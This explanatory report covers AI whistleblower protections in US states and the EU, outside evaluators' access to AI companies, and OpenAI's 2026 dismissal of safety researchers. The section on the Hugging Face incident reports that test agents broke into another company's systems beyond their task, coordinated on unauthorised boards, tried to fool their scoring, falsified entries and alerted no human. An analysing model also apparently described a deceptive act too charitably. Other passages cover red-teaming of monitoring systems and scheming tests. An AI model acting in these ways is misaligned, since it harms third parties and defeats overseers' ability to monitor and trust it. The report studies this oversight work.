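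Illinois employees are better protected by an older law, the state's Whistleblower Act. It protects any employee, not just safety staff, who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". They can report to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, so the researcher in the example of the ten poisoners could report the concern. SB 315 amends the Act to also cover disclosures of violations of the new AI rules.

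An apparent drafting error in Illinois's SB 315 leaves it unclear whether employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. The exemption applies to a covered employee's report "made under Section 30", but employees make their reports under section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about duties under other laws. Legislators probably renumbered the sections and missed the reference. Until they correct it, an employee making a report should ask the Attorney General's office how it will treat the document.

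New York, by contrast, removed the whistleblower section from its RAISE Act in the March 2026 amendments, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The original act, which the governor signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's Attorney General. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has provisions on transparency, incident reports and penalties, but none on whistleblowers.

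New York's general labour law already makes up for much of this loss. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022), since January 2022 the law has protected people who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* includes former employees and independent contractors in the definition of an employee. A contractor who tests models is safer speaking up in New York than in California, even though only California has a special AI provision.

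The United States still has no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security flaw, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Whistleblowers could complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. The bill had not become law in 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to get it right on the first try.

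Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without protecting whistleblowers itself, SB 53's protections could disappear. General employment laws like New York's would be more likely to survive because they aren't specific to AI.

### The European Union and China

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). In their guide to how the two laws work together, Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Karl Koch of AIWI explain that the directive began protecting people who report breaches of the Act on 2 August 2026, although someone reporting a breach of product safety or data protection rules might have been protected earlier.

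The Directive protects almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants, shareholders and people who have left. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. LawAI thinks covering relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Whistleblowers can go to an authority without first reporting to the company. To be protected, they must have had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and showed a breach. They keep this protection even if an investigation finds no breach. They may disclose trade secrets only when doing so is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest.

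Whistleblowers still have to connect the danger to EU law. The AI Act has made this easier, because Article 55 places safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. They think it is unclear whether risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. This is a serious gap, because companies may use a model for a long time before releasing it.

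Some EU countries have also written the Directive into national law more carefully than others. Ireland, for instance, had not yet named an official to receive disclosures about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide.

The European AI Office, which enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, runs its own reporting channel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to such a provider can send anonymous reports and documents in any EU language, then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Until August 2026, confidentiality was the main safeguard, because the Directive did not yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act.

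The tool's description does not restrict where users work, so a researcher in San Francisco could apparently use it. But the Directive protects only people based in the EU or working under an EU contract, so that researcher would have to rely on secrecy for protection when reporting to the AI Office.

China has no whistleblower law written for AI companies. Its market regulators pay rewards for reports of serious violations, including reports from insiders, but this is of little use to a researcher worried about a dangerous capability rather than a broken market rule. Companies such as DeepSeek have not published a policy for reporting such concerns.

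### Four people with the same concern

Suppose four people know that a large company ran its biological weapons test on a weakened model. One is a safety researcher responsible for assessing such risks. Another is an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties. The third is a self-employed contractor who helped run the test, and the last is a safety researcher who resigned a month ago. Each has good reason to think the real model could help someone cause mass deaths, and each writes to a public authority.

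| Person | California: report of the danger | California: report that the company's published summary is misleading | EU: report of a breach of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer without safety duties | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected, unless a court treats them as an employee | Same | Protected |
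| Former employee | Unclear | Unclear | Protected |

The EU column assumes that all four have EU contracts and reasonably believe the faulty test breaches the company's duty to evaluate its model. The contractor's position differs most between the EU and California. LawAI suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a Californian court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to be the test case.

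The former employee's legal position in California is hard to judge because SB 53 doesn't mention people who have left, but New York's law does. California's protection should apply if the company dismissed the researcher for a report they made while employed. A researcher who first speaks up after resigning can't be fired, and the risk is a lawsuit over confidentiality.

If the four were instead worried that the model was alarmingly good at persuading people, and the company had been candid about it, most of the table would no longer apply. Nobody in California could make a protected report, and those in the EU would have to argue that the company had failed to deal with a risk that the AI Act covers.

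### Going public

American law is weakest in protecting public disclosure, which the Right to Warn signatories most wanted protected. SB 53 does not explicitly protect it in any circumstances. The EU Directive does, under conditions similar to those the letter requested. A person may go public if they have reported internally or to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, such as irreversible damage, or if they have reason to fear retaliation or collusion by the authority.

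Three months is far too long for many AI decisions. If the engineer in the example reports on day 5, the period ends around day 96, more than ten weeks after the release. To go public sooner, the engineer would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger without knowing whether a court would agree that it applied. Anyone in that position would be wise to speak to a lawyer before contacting a journalist.

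Many public warnings reveal no secrets. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not accuse any company of hiding anything. An outsider could have written the letter, but it was news that so many insiders agreed with it. The large number of signatories also made signing safer, since no company could easily fire so many people it needed.

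Jacob Coxon acted alone six weeks later. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of a model's training. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without people in charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

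The announcement had more than 115 million views by the time Coxon spoke to Axios the next day. He said he had left two months before any of his equity vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told the reporter. Leaving then counters the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are really advertising. It is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about superintelligence.

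Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he gave a broad warning about where the industry was heading and didn't need confidential documents to support it. SB 53 would have given him little protection, because he addressed the public and a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee. Anthropic's 2024 decision to give up non-disparagement clauses probably mattered more to him than any statute, because he could criticise the company without first working out whether his contract allowed it.

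Anthropic's most substantial public response was Amodei's September essay. In November he followed it with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for legislation that includes outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Its title echoes the July letter. The order of events suggests that Coxon's posts pushed executives to speak and that the letter had already shown them how many of their own staff agreed. Neither the posts nor the letter had led to a law by early December, and a chief executive's essay doesn't oblige the company to delay anything.

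The Right to Warn letter had a slower effect that is harder to trace. About fifteen months after it was published, California protected safety staff who report certain dangers that break no law, a protection the signatories had said was missing. The letter deserves only part of the credit, since OpenAI's exit agreements, the governor's panel and campaigners also contributed, but it described the legal problem clearly enough for a legislator to fix part of it.

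### What going public can cost

Companies are reasonably concerned that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets. A competitor could save months by learning which training method worked, and a researcher who publishes an internal document may not realise which line is valuable. But a warning rarely depends on such details. An engineer can say that a safety test ran on the wrong version of a model without describing how the company trained it.

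When a concern can't be explained without the details, an authority is a better recipient than a newspaper. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. People reporting a danger that breaks no law can't rely on it. California's channels also have no confidentiality requirement, as LawAI notes, so a company has some reason to worry about what happens to a document after it arrives.

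Some safety information is dangerous to publish. If a researcher publishes the exact wording that makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, people who would never have found it can use it immediately. Security researchers handle this problem by reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. AI staff could do the same. If the company ignores them, they can still say publicly what kind of safeguard failed, when they reported it and how the company responded, while leaving out the method.

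The risk that a lone employee is wrong is harder to deal with. Suppose 100 people know enough about a release to judge it, and the model is in fact safe. If each of them, independently, has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear about a catastrophe, the chance that at least one goes public is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

When any member of a group can act alone, whether the group acts can depend on the member who most overestimates the benefit of acting. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more employees who can report a concern on their own, the more likely it is that someone will report a real flaw or raise a false alarm.

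Requiring five people to reach the same view independently before anyone went public would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But the rule fails when few people can see the problem. If ten people witnessed a real danger and each had a 20% chance of recognising it, five or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Colleagues also talk to one another, so five people who agree may be repeating one person's mistake.

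Asking a qualified outsider is a better way to screen a concern than counting how many colleagues share it. Going to an authority first keeps a mistake private while someone checks it, and AIWI's Third Opinion service offers a similar check at an earlier stage. The argument for waiting is weaker when the authority has no power to act or the release is days away. Then a person who has asked qualified outsiders and still believes lives are at risk has a strong case for speaking publicly, even though they might be wrong.

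Executives also fear that a public warning will damage trust inside the company. People say less in meetings if they expect their words to become public, and managers who feel betrayed may limit who sees the results of safety tests, which could make the next danger harder to catch. In the earlier invented example, the chance that the company dealt with a flaw fell from 16% to 7% when the number of witnesses dropped from ten to three.

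Much of that damage depends on how management reacts, however. If a company checks the claim and publishes what it finds, its staff have less reason to go to the press next time. Staff learn to hide their identities more carefully when the company tries to identify the source instead.

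## Giving outside evaluators access to the company

People who hear a public warning usually have to take one employee's word about records they can't see. Outside evaluators can check those records if the company lets them in, and they don't risk losing a job there by reporting what they find. Their access ranges from a short test of an unreleased model to months of work inside the company. The value of their findings depends on what they can see, what the company may redact, who decides on publication and who pays.

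### Testing a model before release

In the most limited form of access, the company lets an outsider test a model. *Updates*, a list of work by the non-profit METR, includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, each with a public summary. These testers can see how the model behaves, but they rely on the company for information about the model's training and safeguards.

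Outside evaluators may not be free to publish their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval before it releases findings, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Readers of a favourable review therefore can't tell whether an unfavourable one stayed private.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. By September 2025 their work with OpenAI covered safeguards against biological misuse and the security of OpenAI's products. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other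 protections made them useless to an attacker. After more analysis, which a shorter test might not have allowed, the team built an attack that worked about half the time.

Government testers have expertise in weapons and espionage that few non-profits can match, and public money pays for their work. But these agreements still depended on the company's consent.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI's tests covered areas including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), made-up facts and scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, though it may go easy if it expects the same in return. More importantly, both companies tested only publicly released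 models, so neither could have warned anyone before a launch.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

A risk report is a company's written case that its models are safe enough. To check that case, a reviewer needs to see some of the evidence behind it. METR reported that when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models in October 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key staff.

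METR has shown that it will publicly disagree with a company it works with. Anthropic's February 2026 report dealt partly with the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and relied on a survey of how its staff used the company's models. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is mildly reassuring evidence that evaluators may be able to publish criticism without being dropped.

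Readers still have to trust Anthropic about the evidence it kept private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR also writes its own assessments of companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR opened the public version by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important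 to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write and gives readers much more information than a blacked-out passage does.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and says the agents were running under reduced safeguards. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own servers, but only OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

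On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. Companies would log incidents systematically and open the most serious to a deeper inquiry, The Decoder reported. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to examine this incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

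The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the cybersecurity test they were taking had contributed. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whose answer could take some of the blame off the model. It was still a fair question, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved as intended, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

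The agreement excluded three of METR's own questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix things.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI is the only public source for both claims.

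METR took no fee, under its standard policy, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The evaluators could state whether the public report left out anything important beyond the omissions that both sides had agreed how to describe, and they reported that it did not. They had quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in a private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public one.

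Much of the argument was over how complete the records were. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 80 selected transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The evaluators asked for more and got about 200 others and, late on the final day, a full copy of the agents' message board. In their first draft, they said they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to carry on without it as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full set would take substantial extra time to put together.

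The evaluators came back for two days, then took a random sample of messages from the board. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack to an agent in their transcripts, and they warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the share it had handed over at roughly 30%, and invited them back. On 15 August it provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search similar to the one METR had asked for.

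METR's final check traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the larger set. If those agents had written only 95% of all messages, a result at least that high would occur about 4% of the time, so METR's estimate of "well over 95%" looks sound. Because some transcripts were truncated, METR could see a little over 90% of the activity.

OpenAI deserves some credit, since it produced the data that showed the weakness of its own first selection. The evaluators' right to describe the gaps probably also mattered, because a public report whose writers said they had seen less than a third of the evidence would have done OpenAI little good.

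The third visit changed the public account of the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. The Decoder had described a theft of test answers, but METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. It also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the ones it spotted were small experiments. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that tried to notify a human.

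Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading to finish them. The evaluators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own model, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it describing one plainly deceptive act too charitably, and wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them elsewhere. The totals are probably reliable, since METR could check them in several ways, but the accounts of what individual agents were thinking deserve more caution.

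OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. According to the report, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. METR had not seen the report beforehand and did not vouch for it.

### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but according to METR (2026), some of the evaluator's colleagues at METR received only a redacted version. METR published more of the findings in May.

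OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein of METR and Kaufman of Redwood (2026) describe the access they had. They could read OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitoring set-up, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They studied how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could defeat the monitoring.

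METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring system and wrote a 61-page internal report for the company. A broad public summary, released on 22 October, described the system as it had stood three months earlier. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI had been expanding the monitoring during the pilot. It told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

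By then both companies had promised outside evaluators more access. In the September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

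Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

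Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. METR is the only evaluator at the top level of access. Evaluators at a middle level see less but can also publish without permission, while those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish.

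The architecture exclusion could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets. For example, METR relies heavily on models' written reasoning to judge what they are doing, and a change in a model's design could make that reasoning less reliable. METR might notice this from the model's behaviour alone, but would take longer to find out why.

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether hard testing brings such behaviour out, whether any model has tried it inside the company, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's published terms, which are unusually clear. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact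 confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives assessors what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can come across things that nobody planned to show them. The objection is a good one, because problems that nobody has listed are the ones an evaluation plan is most likely to miss.

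| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report on four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their raw reasoning, some private evidence | Companies approve their non-public evidence; METR controls the text |
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | OpenAI can redact any non-public information; METR can say if something important is missing |
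| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Code, documentation, about a dozen staff | Broad summary only; evaluators can't disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No veto; narrow redactions, on which METR can comment |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo can explain their effect |

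The two newest arrangements also differ in what the evaluators can do with an employee's concern. An engineer at Anthropic who found that a biological weapons test had run on a weakened model could tell the METR team, which could look into it and publish its view without approval. If the engineer worked at OpenAI, Apollo couldn't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. A biological test is also outside the four claims Apollo is there to examine.

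Neither conversation has much legal protection in California, since SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. The engineer would be relying on the company's permission. OpenAI's staff may hesitate to use the permission they have, because in October the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that, the Associated Press reported, was partly about how one of them had communicated with METR.

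### Access that depends on goodwill

These arrangements are voluntary, and the company can let any of them lapse, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR acknowledges this pressure in its Hugging Face report. Its staff were aware that they might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages were softened. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports a wider concern among researchers and evaluators that the leading companies have too much influence over independent reviews.

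A fixed term would help. If a company committed to two years of access and had to explain publicly any decision to end it early, one harsh report would do the evaluator much less harm. With only four months of access, an evaluator that reports something embarrassing must soon hope that the company will renew it.

Letting a company redact an evaluation of itself is more acceptable when the evaluator can describe what was removed. Of the arrangements in the table, the OpenAI monitoring pilot had the weakest terms on this point, and Anthropic's October terms are the strongest. Even under those terms, when METR and Anthropic disagree about a redaction, readers have only each side's opinion. A second outsider with clearance to read the removed passages, such as a government institute, could settle disagreements without publishing anything secret.

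Money seems a smaller problem than the shortage of organisations doing this work, at least for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and doesn't need company fees. METR lists seven reviews, tests or red-teaming exercises at Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, and it is also one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Redwood staff took part in both of the summer's projects at OpenAI. People who know one another and read the same papers are likely to worry about the same dangers, and a second evaluator adds little if it overlooks the same things as the first. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so a researcher worried about a persuasive model would find few assessors there whose job covers that risk. Anthropic's list is a little more varied. It includes the consultancy Accenture, and Hugging Face is in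 early discussions.

The amount of work is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell noted that large banks, the comparison Anthropic itself uses, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. Krell's company sells security services and has an interest in more auditing, but METR's 30 years of unread transcripts support the point.

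Tips from staff could help a small team of evaluators catch many more flawed safety decisions. Suppose six evaluators have time to examine one safety decision in five properly, which gives them a 20% chance of finding a flawed one on their own. If the ten witnesses from the earlier invented example are free to talk to them, the chance that the evaluators hear of the flaw or find it themselves rises to about 72%, or 46% once the shared fear is included. An embedded team should therefore spend part of its time making itself easy to talk to, and a company that frightens its staff loses much of the benefit of giving evaluators access.

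### Why companies set limits

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, as The Straits Times noted. This can happen unintentionally, because an evaluator who knows how several competitors train their models may find it hard to question one without hinting at what the others do.

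The evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. For the monitoring pilot, OpenAI had its staff accompany the evaluators on site and kept their laptops on the premises, which seems a sensible way to reduce this risk without any loss to the public. Excluding customer data is just as easy to defend, since the data is not really the company's to share.

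Review before publication can also make a report more accurate. METR's team mistook a recurring word in the agents' messages for a stage of their project, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. But OpenAI's comments on the drafts led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone as well as corrections, and readers of the final text can't see these changes. A company could give its factual corrections in writing, let the evaluator publish them beside the report with any secrets removed, and put its complaints about tone in a public reply.

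## Separating permitted sharing from leaking

Outside evaluators working inside a company learn most from staff who talk to them freely, but those staff also know things a rival would pay a great deal for. The company therefore has to tell employees what they may share, with whom, over which channel and with whose approval. These rules are hard to write. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October 2026, and the two sides still disagree about whether its rules were clear.

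### The Astra story and the leak inquiry

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and safety researchers read it to see what a model is doing. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve the chain of thought. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, and all three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had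 written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

By then, Greenblatt was also helping METR with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for it. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

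On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also expressed concern about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

Security staff called in several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal conversations with him. They found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies being the source and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with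 reporters.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If, hypothetically, 60% of safety researchers and 90% of leakers use them, an investigator who gave an employee a 2% chance of being the leaker should raise that to only about 3% after finding the setting switched on.

Without a record of these chats, an innocent employee can't produce the conversation that would clear them, and the company can't show a court what its staff told outsiders. OpenAI lists failing to keep records under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve documents for a lawsuit) as misconduct. Neither side has said whether a hold covered these chats.

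### What each side says

OpenAI seems to have given each researcher a different reason. Korbak wrote that he was told his reason only verbally, and that it was the way he had communicated with METR. He later told the Journal that the company had cited contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Balesni was told on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets.

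Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked almost a year earlier for its removal, and the IT department had never acted. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter on 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of the Astra story and say the article undermined their work on limits that several companies would share. They call the Hugging Face investigation unprecedented and say OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it. They write that after the dismissals, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

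OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

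| Matter | The researchers | OpenAI | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A pretext; the real cause was safety advocacy or contact with outsiders | Repeated breaches of policy on sensitive information | Disputed |
| What information they mishandled | Never shared anything confidential; never got a written explanation | Has not said publicly | Undisclosed |
| Signal | Korbak used it; disappearing messages are normal practice | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Use agreed, importance disputed |
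| The executive's email | One accidental opening, reported at once | No objection to the access itself | What OpenAI did object to is undisclosed |
| Source of the Astra story | Not them | Has not publicly named a source | Undisclosed |
| The letter's recommendations | Embed outside evaluators, keep models monitorable, support open dialogue with outside experts | "Strongly" agrees | Agreed in words |

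OpenAI's claim to have "clear policies" and the letter's reference to "guessing" may both be accurate. A general ban on disclosing secrets without permission is clear, but it gives little guidance to someone whose job for a month was to hand company records to outsiders.

The public doesn't know what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to disclose this publicly, but those reasons are much weaker when a researcher it dismissed asks, since that person already knows the information they handled. Korbak, for his part, had an approved channel to Greenblatt in the internal Slack, and neither he nor the company has explained publicly why some of the conversation moved to Signal. An outsider can't fairly decide the case on this record.

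Redwood and METR both told the Journal that they take confidentiality seriously. METR declined to comment on the dismissals and has since hired Greenblatt. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December.

### The 2024 dismissal

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

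Like Balesni, Aschenbrenner believed that the document he sent was safe to share. In both cases, the person who wanted outside comments also judged what counted as secret, and a company can reasonably object to that. But OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it fired him for. thezvi thinks that being this specific made the company look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. If so, OpenAI learned the wrong lesson, because remaining staff can at least see what to avoid from a specific charge, while a vague one leads them to avoid anything similar.

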